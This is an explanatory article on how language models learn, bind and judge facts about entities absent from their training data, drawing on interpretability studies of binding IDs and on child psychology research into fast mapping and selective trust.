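# How language models bind and trust facts about entities they never saw in training

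## Entities a model has never seen

A large language model is a neural network that writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next in a text. It learns facts about the world, such as capitals, authors and the birthplaces of footballers, from the enormous collection of documents its developers train it on. People also ask it about things those documents never mentioned. A customer might want to compare a phone that came out last week with an older one, a doctor might paste in notes about a patient, and a student might ask about a disease that somebody made up. The model usually answers fluently in all these cases, so readers can tell little from the fluency about where an answer came from.

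*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) defines an entity as a single named thing, such as a person, place or technical term, which may be real, from known fiction or invented. An attribute is a property that a text states about an entity, such as a job or a home town. An entity is novel to a model if the training data contained nothing about it, or nothing that the model can recall.

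Consider two invented people. Ilse Varnholt repairs organs in Tromsø. Tomas Beckrell keeps bees in Porto.

### Where a fact can come from

A model asked for the capital of Hungary will answer Budapest, even if the user's message doesn't contain the answer. The fact comes from the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while people use the model. Whatever a model keeps from training is its stored knowledge. That knowledge includes nothing about Ilse Varnholt, so a model can answer where she works only if the sentences about her are in its context, meaning all the text available to it at that moment: the user's message, any documents, and any search results.

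Software first cuts the context into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Porto" may well be one token, while "Varnholt" is probably several. At each token, the model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, layer by layer. They last only as long as the model is working on the text. Attention lets the computation at one token use the activations at earlier ones. Without it, the model could not connect "bees" with "Tomas". Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found in *Do I Know This Entity?* that in Google's Gemma 2 models, attention in early layers gathers an entity's name into its last token, and attention in later layers carries the entity's attributes from there to the position where the answer begins.

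Reading does not change a model's weights, so the model has to store a fact that exists only in the context in its activations. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, illustrate this with a text in which Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. To answer that Bob lives in Bangkok, a model must combine the link between Bob and Thailand from the context with the link between Thailand and Bangkok from its weights. Many questions about novel entities require both sources.

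Researchers use interventions, which change particular activations, to find out what those activations contribute. Feng and Steinhardt run a model on one text (say, the sentences about Ilse and Tomas) and then on a second text with the same structure but different people and towns. They replace the activations at "Tromsø" in the first text with those at a town in the second, leave everything else unchanged, and ask the model where Ilse works. If the answer switches to the new town, the replaced activations carried the information. If the answer stays the same, they played no part in it. This is better evidence than a correlation between activations and facts, because a model can carry information that it never uses.

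New facts also become usable faster in the context than in the weights. In *Complementary Roles of Activation and Parametric Memory in Few-Shot Learning*, Niu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave four small models, of roughly 1 to 8 billion weights, sets of 50 examples stating facts about invented words. With the examples in the context, every model answered all 300 test questions correctly. When the researchers instead trained the weights on the same examples and tested the models without the text, accuracy was at most 5% after 20 updates, and one model reached only 4.67% after 200. Ordinary training does get facts into weights, using far more text and many more updates, so the low accuracy probably reflects slow learning more than limited capacity. Still, putting facts about Ilse Varnholt in the context is the practical way to let a model use them immediately.

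A prompt can contradict what a model memorised in training. For example, a model whose training ended before the summer of 2026 has Argentina stored as football's world champions, but a prompt may include the news that Spain won that year's final. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, use this example to argue that a model should usually follow the context, but not always, since somebody may have planted falsehoods in the prompt. They tested 31 models on false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London". On questions about who wrote a book, the smaller models hardly ever fell back on a memorised answer, but several of them had none to fall back on, because they could not name a single author correctly in a control without the false statement. A model has no stored facts at all about a novel entity, so good performance on one reveals little about how the model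 behaves when context and memory conflict.

### Testing the definition

A name that is new to one version of a model can be familiar to the next. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* by training models on synthetic documents about invented entities. Qwen3-14B's average estimate of the probability that these entities were real rose from about 25% before the training to about 95% afterwards.

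An entity that does not exist is not necessarily novel to a model. Wakanda is fictional, for example, but a model can still recall a good deal about it. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) separates fictional cities, medicines and words from newly synthesised ones, on the grounds that many of the fictional ones probably appeared in training data. Nutter and colleagues likewise separate Cyberdyne Systems, the company in the *Terminator* films, from Orrenhaus Labs, which they made up. An entity can also be real but novel to a model, as most living people are.

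A real entity that first appeared after training ended is novel, but a new fact about an older entity does not make that entity novel. *ViAdminShift* (2026) tests models on Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, in which some units absorbed others. When the prompt contained no date, 12 of the 16 models in one comparison gave only the pre-reform answer 89–100% of the time. The models already have plenty of information about these places, so the places are not novel entities. The models default to the pre-reform answer even in some cases where a differently worded question would elicit the new one.

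Obscure real people are a harder case, and are the reason for the words "nothing that the model can recall". *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) separates facts that a model never stored from facts that it stored but cannot recall. It counts a fact as stored if the model can complete it when given the original Wikipedia passage up to the missing word. It counts the fact as known only if the model also answers plain questions about it, in different phrasings and in both directions (which venue hosted the band's first gig, and which band played its first gig at the venue). Of 2,150 facts, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% but could not recall 25–33% without reasoning first. Obscurity hurt recall much more than storage. The gap between popular and obscure facts was a few percentage points for storage and often more than 25 for recall. Reasoning before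 answering recovered 40–65% of the facts that the models had stored but could not recall directly.

A minor historical figure may be novel to a model under one phrasing and not under another, which complicates the definition of a novel entity. Even obscure Wikipedia subjects are relatively well documented, and the problem is presumably worse for someone mentioned twice in a local newspaper. Experimenters mostly deal with this by setting a threshold and discarding entities near it. Ferrando and colleagues call an entity known if the model gets at least two of its attributes right and unknown if it gets them all wrong, and they drop the rest. They acknowledge that a lucky guess can put an entity in the wrong category.

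If a user's dentist is named Michael Jordan, the dentist is a novel entity, because novelty depends on the person, not the name. But the model has stored many facts about the basketball player with the same name, and the context has to keep it from applying them to the dentist.

Compounds of familiar words raise the opposite difficulty. *PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026), a large test of how models respond to non-existent concepts, includes names such as "levamisole dermatitis" and "Delta Air train crash", made by recombining parts of real names. A reader who knows that levamisole is a drug and dermatitis is a skin inflammation can work out roughly what "levamisole dermatitis" would be if it existed. The compound therefore counts as a novel entity, but a model can make an educated guess about it.

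### Certifying that something is new

A made-up name may already be in use. Jung and Gonen generated 109,573 candidate names and found that 28.3% of them appeared in Dolma, a public corpus of about 2.6 trillion tokens. More than 5,000 appeared there over a thousand times each.

Asking a language model to invent names creates another problem, because models reuse the same ones. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, collected 44,782 stories from 20 models. Under an ordinary prompt, two characters picked at random from one model's output shared a first name 7.3% of the time on average, and Elara and Elias were among the names that recurred. Lists of forbidden names mostly shifted the repetition to other names. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) looked for the origin of such habits in one open model, OLMo 3, and found the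 stock names and motifs in only about 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in its later training, which was evidently enough to produce them. A surname can still make the full name unique, but a model asked for a new character may produce one that appeared in its training data.

A more systematic method is to rename real entities. In *SynthWorlds*, Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) took a web of real facts and gave every entity a new name of the same kind, so that Geoffrey Hinton became Caleb Ardent and the University of Toronto became the University of Metrovale. They also altered the dates. The aim is to remove facts about particular entities and keep everything else, so a model can still use general knowledge, such as the fact that universities have students.

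Researchers can also use real things that are newer than the model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which its developer says its knowledge ends. Ferrando and colleagues did this with 283 song titles, and acknowledged that some might overlap with the training data anyway. Stated cutoffs turn out to be rough:

- Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *FinCutBench*, asked models about financial news month by month and estimated when accuracy bottomed out. For GPT-6 Astra that was June 2026, against an official cutoff of 30 April. For GPT-5.6 Sol it was also June, against an official date in mid-February, though the estimate for Sol is less precise.
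- The error can run the other way. *LLMLagBench* (2025) put the effective cutoff of the open model GPT-OSS-120B at September 2023, where OpenAI had declared July 2024. The model itself, when asked, gave September 2021.
- A developer may publish more than one date. Anthropic gives February 2025 for Claude Haiku 4.5's reliable knowledge and July 2025 for its training data as a whole, so a product from that April is newer than one and older than the other.

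*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) recommends using a model's release date as the safe bound on its knowledge, with the caveat that developers sometimes add later facts to the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. Even a product launched after the release date may not be new to the model, because the press may have reported its name months before the launch.

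The third method is to search a large corpus and keep only names with no matches. It is the most convincing of the three, but it also lets some existing names through. When Jung and Gonen checked 2,260 of their surviving names with a web search, it flagged 4.6% as existing. A variant of the name appeared in the corpus for 6.9%, though some of those variants meant something else. Their corpus also stops in 2023. Dropping the doubtful names barely changed their results, so the noise is modest. A more general weakness of text search is that documents do not always use an entity's standard name. *LMEnt* (2025) compared text search with software that identifies which entity a passage is about, and the software found more passages for all but the most prominent entities in Wikipedia. A catalogue is not a good substitute for a search either. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) found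 a correlation of only 0.29 between how often entities occur in the database Wikidata and how often they occur in Dolma.

It also matters whether the corpus searched is the one the model was trained on. Dolma is the training data of one model that Jung and Gonen tested, and a stand-in for the rest. Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026), in *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, avoided this problem by studying the Pythia models, which EleutherAI trained only on a public corpus, the Pile. In samples from each type of fact, real entities had a median of 112 to 1,989 matches in the training text and invented ones a median of 0 to 2. Invented people had the most accidental matches, as one would expect given how many people there are. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) instead changes the model, masking entities throughout the training text so that the model has little chance to store anything about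 them. Neither option exists for the leading commercial models, whose training data outsiders cannot search. For those models, about the best available evidence that an entity is new is an odd name with no matches in public text.

### Four questions about two strangers

By that standard, Ilse Varnholt and Tomas Beckrell are only plausibly novel. Their first names are common, their towns are well known, and there may be a real person named Beckrell. But the people described are new, which is enough to separate four questions that are easy to confuse.

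A model has to associate the organs and Tromsø with Ilse, and the bees and Porto with Tomas. Researchers call this binding. Testing it takes two people, because with Ilse alone, a model could answer correctly by repeating the only town mentioned.

A model must generalise to infer anything else about Ilse and Tomas. The sentences don't specify whether Ilse's organs are musical or human, but her trade implies that they are musical, since people don't usually describe a surgeon as repairing organs that way. It follows from the text that Tomas works in Portugal, and he has probably been stung. That Ilse is Norwegian is a guess from the name of a town, and a model that states it as fact has added something the text does not contain.

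Without the two sentences, a model asked where Ilse Varnholt was born should detect that it has no information about her and decline to answer, which is called abstention. Inventing a birthplace is called confabulation. Recognition concerns whether the model has any internal signal that a name is unknown. It is independent of binding, because a model could match Ilse and Tomas to the right facts when the text is in view and still invent a birthplace for Ilse when it isn't.

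Finally, a model has to judge whether to trust a claim about an entity it has never seen. Perhaps Tomas keeps no bees, and the sentence comes from a page that sells honey under his name. A model can correct a false claim about the capital of Poland using facts stored in its weights, but it has no stored facts about Tomas, so it can judge the claim only by its plausibility, its source and the evidence given for it.

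## Fast mapping in children and in models

The sentence "Ilse Varnholt repairs organs in Tromsø" contains a new name and some facts to attach to it. Small children are in a similar position whenever they hear a new word. Psychologists call the first quick link between a new word and its meaning fast mapping, and AI researchers have borrowed the term for systems that can use a word after one or a few examples. The comparison is useful, but children are worse at fast mapping than the term suggests, and they fail in different ways from models.

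### The chromium experiment

Carey and Bartlett (1978), in *Acquiring a Single New Word*, wanted to find the limits of three-year-olds' word learning, so they made the lesson as casual as possible. Each of 19 children heard a nursery teacher say something like "Bring me the chromium one. Not the red one, the chromium one." The chromium one was olive green. A child could ignore the word "chromium" and still fetch the right one by avoiding red. Seven to ten days later, a research assistant tested what the child had learned. About ten weeks after the first lesson, the teacher used the word twice more, and the assistant repeated the tests.

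The results after a single hearing were modest. When the assistant asked for the chromium one among nine colours, 8 of the 19 children pointed to olive, but so did 6 of 20 children who had never heard the word, presumably because olive stood out. This difference was not significant, and it was only marginal after the later lessons, when 10 of the 19 chose olive. The assistant also asked whether various words were colours, including "chromium" and the made-up "tearval". Of the eight children who could do this task, four accepted "chromium" and rejected "tearval", so those four had probably learned that "chromium" was a colour word. One child called olive "crum".

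By the end, the children had learned different things. Two treated "chromium" as another word for green. A few seemed to know that olive had a name of its own but couldn't produce it. One child had learned everything the tests covered, and eight showed no sign of learning. To Carey and Bartlett's surprise, children who knew nine or more colour words did no better than children who knew four or fewer.

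Carey and Bartlett used "fast mapping" only for the first phase of learning, in which a child picks up a small part of what there is to know about a word. They called the slow process that follows "extended mapping". Carey (2011), in *Beyond Fast Mapping*, still described the result of the fast phase as "an initial partial meaning". Swingley (2010), in *Fast Mapping and Slow Mapping in Children's Word Learning*, explains that later researchers mostly used an easier task. They taught words more explicitly, shortened or dropped the delay, offered two choices instead of nine, and mostly taught names of objects. Children did very well under these conditions, and the 1978 experiment came to be known for showing similar success. *Remembering New Words* (2013), a review, credits it with showing that children can learn and retain a meaning after one brief exposure, citing the 8 children out of 19.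 This overstates the evidence, because many children in the control group also chose olive.

The term "fast mapping" now covers three different abilities: picking out what a new word refers to, remembering the link later, and extending the word to new cases. Children can be good at one of these and bad at another.

### Picking the right object

A child who sees a cup and an artist's palette, and has no word for the palette, will usually choose the palette when asked for the "pilson". The standard explanation is mutual exclusivity, the assumption that each object has only one label. The cup already has a label, so the child takes the new word to mean the palette. *The role of speaker accuracy and mutual exclusivity* (Banerjee and Gangopadhyay, 2026) describes experiments by Markman and Wachtel in 1988 in which three-year-olds behaved this way when they had an unfamiliar object to choose. When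 they could already name the only object in front of them, they tended to take the new word as naming a part or a property of it.

Children can drop the assumption that an object has only one name. They accept that a poodle is also a dog if someone explains that poodles are a type of dog, and they rely on the assumption less when the speaker is unlikely to know an object's usual name. Researchers disagree about whether children follow such a rule at all, since a simple attraction to new things would also lead them to choose the unfamiliar object when they hear a new word.

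Mutual exclusivity works fairly well for toddlers learning the names of household objects, but it would work badly for most text about people, where "Ilse Varnholt", "Ms Varnholt" and "the organ repairer" may all refer to the same person.

### Remembering it five minutes later

In *Fast mapping but poor retention by 24-month-old infants*, Horst and Samuelson (2008) describe four experiments in which two-year-olds chose the objects that new words referred to. The children chose very accurately but remembered the words very poorly five minutes later. They retained the words only when the experimenter picked up each object after the child's choice, pointed to it and named it again.

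Older children do better, but they also forget a lot. In *Where's the Advantage?*, Bredemann and Vlach (2021) showed pairs of drawings, such as a key and an invented object, to 39 preschoolers averaging about four years old and asked "Which one is the wug?" The children chose the invented object 79% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The experimenters then paired the same invented object with a sock and asked for the "dax". Exclusivity no longer helped, because both objects now had names, and the children chose the invented object only 58% of the time. Five minutes later, with three drawings to choose from, they picked the right one 46% of the time for first names and 43% for second names. Adults fell from 86% to 59% on the first names. Another group of children, given 4 words instead of 40, scored higher but still fell from 97% to 78%.

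Bredemann and Vlach conclude that exclusivity helps children choose but doesn't help them remember, which seems right. They also suggest that children forget words faster when they learn them by exclusion, but the evidence for this is weaker. Performance fell by 33 percentage points for first names and 14 for second names, but the children had hardly linked the second names to the objects to begin with, so they had less to forget.

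The memory test was also easier than it looks. The three drawings showed the right object, a familiar object, and an invented object the child had never seen, so a child could choose correctly by recognising the object from earlier, without remembering which word went with it. Asking a model about Ilse when the text mentions nobody else has the same problem. Horst and Samuelson controlled for how familiar the objects in their test were, which makes their result more convincing, although the children they tested were younger.

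Other experiments found that children remember new words for much longer. In the best-known one, Markson and Bloom (1997) found that children still remembered new words a month after exposure, according to *Rapid fast mapping abilities in 2 year olds* (Spiegel and Halberda, 2011). Markson and Bloom also found that this retention was not specific to words. This matters for comparing children with models, because models mostly have to attach facts to a name.

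Age explains part of the disagreement, since the findings of long retention come mainly from children aged three and over. The way the adult introduces the word matters too. Axelsson, Swinton and colleagues (2021), in *Prior Exposure and Toddlers' Sleep-Related Memory for Novel Words*, repeated each name while its object moved away from the others on the screen. Their two-and-a-half-year-olds still remembered words at above-chance rates the next morning, whether or not they had napped. In the group's previous study, without this repetition, children who napped kept what they had learned, while those who stayed awake had forgotten much of it by the next morning. Vlach and Sandhofer (2012), in *Fast mapping across time*, found that children forget fast-mapped words at about the rate people forget other things. So fast mapping may just be ordinary memory for material the child has had little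 chance to learn.

A child can remember what one object is called without knowing what else the word covers, so memory for a word and its extension to new cases have to be tested separately. Bredemann and Vlach tested only memory, using the same drawings the children had learned from. Three- and four-year-olds can extend a new word to other members of a category after one example. Children can also use very incomplete knowledge of a word. In a study by Yuan and Fisher that Swingley describes, two-year-olds retained the grammar of a new verb without its meaning. They overheard sentences like "Jim is gonna blick the cat", with nothing to show what blicking was. A day or two later, when asked to find blicking, they looked longer at a scene with two participants.

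### Whom children believe

Children also consider who is talking. In a 2004 experiment by Koenig and colleagues, one speaker named familiar objects correctly and another named them incorrectly. The speakers then gave a new object different names, "mido" and "toma", and the children consistently chose the name the accurate speaker used. Psychologists call this selective trust, and children tend to show it by about age four. Koenig and Harris found in 2005 that preschoolers mistrust ignorant speakers as well as inaccurate ones.

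It is less clear whether children fail to learn from speakers they distrust, or learn what the speaker said but don't believe it. Sabbagh and Shafman tried to distinguish these possibilities in 2009, using one speaker who knew the names of things and one who didn't. Four- and five-year-olds answered correctly for both speakers when asked which object the speaker had *said* was the modi, but favoured the knowledgeable speaker when asked which object *is called* a modi. They had apparently remembered the ignorant speaker's label as something the speaker said, rather than as the object's name.

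Banerjee and Gangopadhyay tested selective trust against mutual exclusivity in 24 children aged four to seven. The children saw two speakers, one who named six familiar objects correctly and one who named all six incorrectly. Afterwards, every child could identify which speaker had been accurate. Both speakers then taught new words while a familiar and an unfamiliar object were on the screen, with a bouncing movement to mark the one they meant. In one session they named the unfamiliar object, as mutual exclusivity predicts. In the other, they gave a new name to the familiar object, such as a ball or a cake. The children were tested within 30 seconds, and chance was 50%.

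| What the speakers named | Objects in the test | Accurate speaker's words | Inaccurate speaker's words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar object | Unfamiliar | 61% | 71% |
| Familiar object | Unfamiliar | 47% | 48% |
| Familiar object | Familiar | 47% | 58% |

Only the two scores in the top row were reliably above chance. The children learned from both speakers when the new word named a new object, but from neither when it named an object they already had a word for. In the second case they didn't fall back on exclusivity either, which would have led them to attach the words to the unfamiliar objects. The speaker's record made no significant difference anywhere, whereas in a 2012 study by Krogh-Jespersen and Echols, two-year-olds accepted a second name for a familiar object more readily from an accurate speaker.

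This result does not show that older children ignore reliability, because with 24 children the experiment could detect only fairly large effects. Both speakers also named the same objects, and at test a third voice asked the child to "find the dep". A child who thought the inaccurate speaker was wrong could still answer by remembering what that speaker had called the object, much as Sabbagh and Shafman's children did. The experiment showed more clearly that a conflict with what children already knew stopped them from learning the word at all. Models also have to weigh a source's reliability against what they learned in training, but they need not do it in the same way.

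### Teaching machines to learn words quickly

*Grounded Language Learning Fast and Slow* (Hill, Tieleman and colleagues, 2020) describes an early attempt to build fast mapping into an AI system. An agent moved around a simulated room and looked at three objects, and the program gave it a nonsense name for each ("This is a dax"). The program then rearranged the room and named one object for the agent to pick up. The program reassigned the names every round, so storing them in its weights didn't help the agent.

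Every design the researchers tried stayed at the guessing rate of 33% until they added a second training goal, reconstructing what the agent had just seen and heard. With that goal, two designs reached 98% at remembering names within a round. One was a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and the other had an external memory that stored images under the words that accompanied them. The agent extended a name to a different object of the same kind only about 55% of the time, rising to 88% after training that specifically required it.

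Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning*, applied the same idea to text. Their method, Minnow, takes several sentences that use an uncommon word, such as "ski", and replaces the word with a placeholder:

- Susie learned to [new-token] last winter.
- People [new-token] on tall mountains where there's lots of snow.

The model has to predict further sentences that use the word. Training repeats this with thousands of words, each replaced by the same placeholder, so the model can't store a meaning for the placeholder. It can instead learn to work out a word's meaning from the sentences in front of it. This is called meta-learning, because training on many small learning problems makes the model better at the next one.

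Wang and colleagues trained small models from scratch on 5.8 million tokens of speech to children, on the order of what a child hears in a year. They then gave the models four example sentences for each of four words absent from their training data, and tested whether the models could pick the word that belonged in a further sentence. The models were right 72% of the time, against 25% for guessing. Llama-3 8B, a 2024 model trained on vastly more text, scored 71%. A similar comparison on more varied text gave 77% and 78%, respectively.

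These scores may overstate what models learn about a new word, because a model could match a sentence about mountains to other sentences about snow without learning much about the missing word. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested whether models could tell, for example, a new noun from a new verb after one example of each, using test sentences on unrelated subjects. Llama-3 8B scored 64% before Minnow training and 83% after it, where guessing gives 50%. The training changed only the numbers representing two special tokens, the placeholder and the separator between sentences, so most of the ability must already have been in the model. The untrained model may also have been at a disadvantage, because its version of the test used the word "dax" instead of a placeholder, and the DAX is Germany's main share index.

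The trained model's definitions resemble the partial meanings learned by the children in Carey and Bartlett's study. From one sentence about a disappointed watch collector, the model defined "swiz" as "a thing that is not genuine or authentic", which leaves out deception. It could also go beyond its evidence. Given sentences about the Hittites with the name hidden, it correctly placed them in Turkey in one continuation, but in another it credited them with popularising an alchemical symbol first known from Egypt.

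Most of the words in the Llama tests were real, so the model may have recognised some of them. The model also learned only one word at a time, so the tests don't show how well a model keeps several new words apart.

### Learning curves

Minnow-trained models learn new words from context. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) compares children with models on the slower process of building a vocabulary, which in a model means changing the weights.

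Frank used parents' reports of which words 1,841 children could say, collected repeatedly between the ages of 8 and 36 months in English, Norwegian and Japanese. In Frank's model, the probability that a child says a word depends on the gap between the child's ability, θ, and the word's difficulty, δ:

P = exp(θ − δ) / (1 + exp(θ − δ))

Ability grows with age t according to

θ = ξ + κ log(t/a₀) + log H

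where ξ is the child's starting efficiency, a₀ a reference age, and H a constant for waking hours. The important number is κ. The odds that a child says a given word rise in proportion to age raised to the power κ. If κ is 1, every hour of listening adds the same amount, and doubling a child's age doubles the odds. If κ is above 1, later experience counts for more.

The estimates of κ for the five groups of children ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. Even at 10.6, doubling a child's age multiplies the odds by about 1,500. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while an older child can hear "ibex" a few times at the zoo and repeat it the next day.

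Frank then trained models with the GPT-2 architecture on up to 24 million words of speech to children, roughly what a three-year-old has heard, and measured how quickly each word became predictable. The values of κ clustered around 1. Frank also found no acceleration when training separate models on larger and larger portions of the text. More data improved the models, but earlier learning did not make later learning more efficient.

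Children's brains mature over these years, and their memory and processing speed improve, so the high values of κ don't measure "learning to learn" alone. Parents' reports also reflect how readily a child talks. But measurement details can't easily explain a gap as large as the one between 1 and 10, and Frank found the gap again when applying the same word-by-word method to both children and models.

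The results from Frank and from Wang and colleagues are compatible. Training on a child-sized amount of text can make a model good at using new words in context, if the training targets that skill, while the model still learns vocabulary into its weights just as slowly.

### How far the comparison holds

A model that reads about Ilse Varnholt and then says where she works is doing something like a child choosing the palette. Both use what is in front of them and what they already know, and both can succeed without remembering anything afterwards. A model's score when the text is in view should therefore be compared with a child's immediate choice, such as the 79% or 97% in Bredemann and Vlach's experiments, rather than with what the child remembers five minutes later.

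Even here the likeness is partial, because the child has to work out what "pilson" refers to, while the sentence about Ilse is explicit about who repairs organs. Reading that sentence is more like watching an adult hold up an object and name it. The model's task is more like the child's when the text is ambiguous, for example when "the newcomer" moved to Porto and could be either of two people.

The analogy fails for retention. A child's memory of a new word fades over minutes or days, and a nap or repetition can strengthen it. A fact in a model's context doesn't fade, but it is lost when the text is removed. To keep it, someone must train it into the weights or save it in an external memory and supply it again later. Saved notes are practical, but a model that uses them is reading about Ilse again, as a child might look up a word in a notebook.

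Some researchers have claimed that people have a special mechanism for storing new words permanently after one exposure, which would make the comparison with models more interesting. According to a leading theory of memory, the hippocampus takes in new information quickly, and the neocortex gradually takes over long-term storage. In 2011, Sharon and colleagues reported that four adults with hippocampal damage, who were bad at deliberately memorising names, could learn the names of rare animals and fruits normally through a fast-mapping task. Each participant saw an unknown object next to a known one and answered a question that required working out which was which. A week later, the patients still did as well as healthy people. This suggested that fast mapping could store words directly in the neocortex, which would be rather like a model storing a fact in its weights after reading one sentence.

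The finding has not held up well. Cooper, Greve and Henson (2018), in *Little evidence for Fast Mapping (FM) in adults*, reviewed the attempts to repeat it. One closely matched study of seven patients found no benefit, and neither did two studies with a modified task. The only successful replication in patients came from the original group and involved three people. Healthy adults usually learned more when told to memorise the names. Recordings of brain activity are more favourable. The adults in *Neurophysiological Correlates of Fast Mapping of Novel Words in the Adult Brain* (2019) had to identify one unknown object among familiar ones, and Vasilyeva, Knyazeva and colleagues (2025), in *Neurophysiological evidence of single-shot semantic mapping in the developing brain*, found a changed response to new words in preschoolers after a single presentation. A changed response soon after learning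 shows that the brain has registered the word, but it doesn't show that the learning bypassed the hippocampus or that the person will remember the word a week later.

Adults can learn a word from one exposure, as the adults in Bredemann and Vlach's study did, but it is unclear whether they have a separate mechanism for it. If they don't, people resemble models in having a quick way to take in new facts and a slower way to store them permanently. But the hippocampus can hold a new name for days after a conversation ends, and the name can move to long-term storage without the training run a model would need.

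## Binding facts to the right name

A new fact in a model's activations is useful only if the model also tracks whom the fact is about. Suppose a model reads that Ilse Varnholt works in Tromsø and Tomas Beckrell works in Porto, but its activations record only that the text contained the words "Ilse", "Tomas", "Tromsø" and "Porto". A text that put Ilse in Porto and Tomas in Tromsø would contain the same four words, so the activations would not distinguish the two cases. Researchers call the problem of linking each fact to the right person the binding problem.

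*Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines binding precisely for models that process images. It measures binding as the information that activations carry about which objects are in a scene, beyond what follows from a list of the features present. For example, knowing that a picture contains red, blue, a circle and a square doesn't tell you whether the circle is red. The same measure works for text. If two people live in two different towns, there are two possible pairings, so a model that has only the list of words lacks one bit of information. With twenty people in twenty different towns, there are 20! possible pairings, and the model lacks about 61 bits.

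A model can lose binding information while keeping the features. In the vision models that Huang and colleagues tested, the single token that summarises a whole image carried less than half of the binding information, although the full set of image tokens carried almost all of it.

Language models must have some way other than distance to mark which town belongs with which name. Picking the town nearest to the name works for the sentences about Ilse and Tomas, but it fails for "Ilse and Tomas work in Tromsø and Porto respectively", which models also handle.

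### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt propose that a model gives each entity and its attribute a shared tag, called a binding ID. If a prompt says that Ilse works in Tromsø and Tomas works in Porto, Ilse and Tromsø would both get tag 0, and Tomas and Porto would both get tag 1. To answer where Tomas works, the model finds the tag on "Tomas" and looks for the town with the same tag. The tag contains no information about the person or the town.

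The hypothesis also specifies how the activations store the tag. For an entity e or an attribute a in pair number k, the activations are a sum of two vectors (lists of numbers):

entity: Γ_E(e, k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k)

attribute: Γ_A(a, k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)

The f terms represent the content, such as "Tomas" or "Porto", and the b terms represent the tag. If this is right, researchers should be able to change either the tag or the content without changing the other.

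The main experiments used LLaMA-30b, an early open model from Meta, with short texts about two people who live in the capitals of two countries. To test what they call factorisability, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the activations at the first country with those at the first country of another text. The model then matched the first person with the new country, and its match for the second person didn't change. The hypothesis predicts this result, because the new country also came from a first pair and so carried tag 0. When the researchers replaced the activations for both the first person and the first country, the model could answer about the new person, but it gave all the candidates roughly equal probabilities when asked about the original person.

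The researchers also tested whether binding was independent of position. Models of this family add information about a token's position separately at every layer, so the researchers could make two sets of activations appear to have swapped places in the text without changing their content. If the model had matched people to countries by position, its answers should have switched, but they hardly changed. Countries that appeared later in the text became slightly more probable, but this happened whichever person the question was about.

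The most direct test swapped the binding IDs of two countries. Nobody can read a binding ID directly from the activations, but the difference between two of them is easy to estimate. Feng and Steinhardt averaged the activations at the second country over 500 texts and subtracted the average at the first country. The particular countries cancel out, leaving the difference between binding ID 1 and binding ID 0. Adding this difference to the first country's activations and subtracting it from the second's should swap their binding IDs. The table gives the model's accuracy, scored against the original text.

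| Tags exchanged | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| The attributes' | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| The entities' | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

With two cities to choose from, near-zero accuracy means the model almost always gave the other person's city. Swapping the entities' tags as well made the pairs match again, and accuracy recovered. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect, so the result depends on the direction of the change, not just on disturbing the model.

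The model also reasoned from the altered pairs. A harder version of the task added facts such as "The person living in Paris likes tan" and asked which colour someone liked. The larger LLaMA-65b answered correctly 73–79% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 24–28% when the researchers swapped one set of tags, and returned to 71–77% when they swapped both.

Tags can also separate people who share a name. In one set of texts, Carol from Italy and Carol from Japan had different hobbies, and the model had to tell them apart by country. It did so perfectly, and swapping the tags reversed its answers. This is some evidence that a model could keep a user's dentist named Michael Jordan separate from the basketball player. But both Carols were introduced in the context, so the experiment didn't test whether tags work when the model already knows a celebrity with the same name from training.

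Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs in every sufficiently large model they examined from the LLaMA and Pythia families, and the swaps worked better in larger models. But models do not always use binding IDs. When a text listed multiple-choice options, such as "A: Negative" and "C: Positive", the model Tulu-13b stored the letter directly with the option's text. Replacing the activations at just "ative" and the space after it with those from a second text changed which letter the model gave, although those characters were identical in both texts.

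### Order of mention

The experiments with swapped tags don't show where the tags come from. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, trace them to the order in which a text mentions things. They used texts that put seven objects in seven lettered boxes, and looked at the activations at the box's name in the question. For example, one text put coffee in Box Z, then a stone, a map, a coat and a string, each in its own box. In the middle layers of Llama2-7B, the boxes' positions along one direction in the activations followed their order of mention, regardless of their letters and contents.

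Moving along that direction changed the answer. For example, the model normally answered coffee when asked about Box Z, but one step along the direction gave the stone and two steps gave the map. Three steps, however, still gave the map, and four skipped the coat and gave the string. Dai and colleagues explain that each position in the list occupies a range along the direction, so a fixed step can fall short of the next range or overshoot it.

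Order of mention is different from position in the text. Adding "I will find out that" to the front shifts every later word by several tokens without changing which box comes first. The researchers varied the length of such openings and found that the direction they had identified correlated strongly with order but hardly at all with length. This also helps explain position independence, because once the activations encode that a pair came second, changing their apparent position in the text makes little difference.

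However, the direction encodes less than the term "binding" suggests. Dai and colleagues rewrote the texts to mention objects and boxes without putting one inside the other, for example by saying that a bell and Box F "are scattered around". The ordering stayed almost the same. So the direction mainly encodes that the bell and Box F both came second, and a model needs something else to represent whether the bell is in the box.

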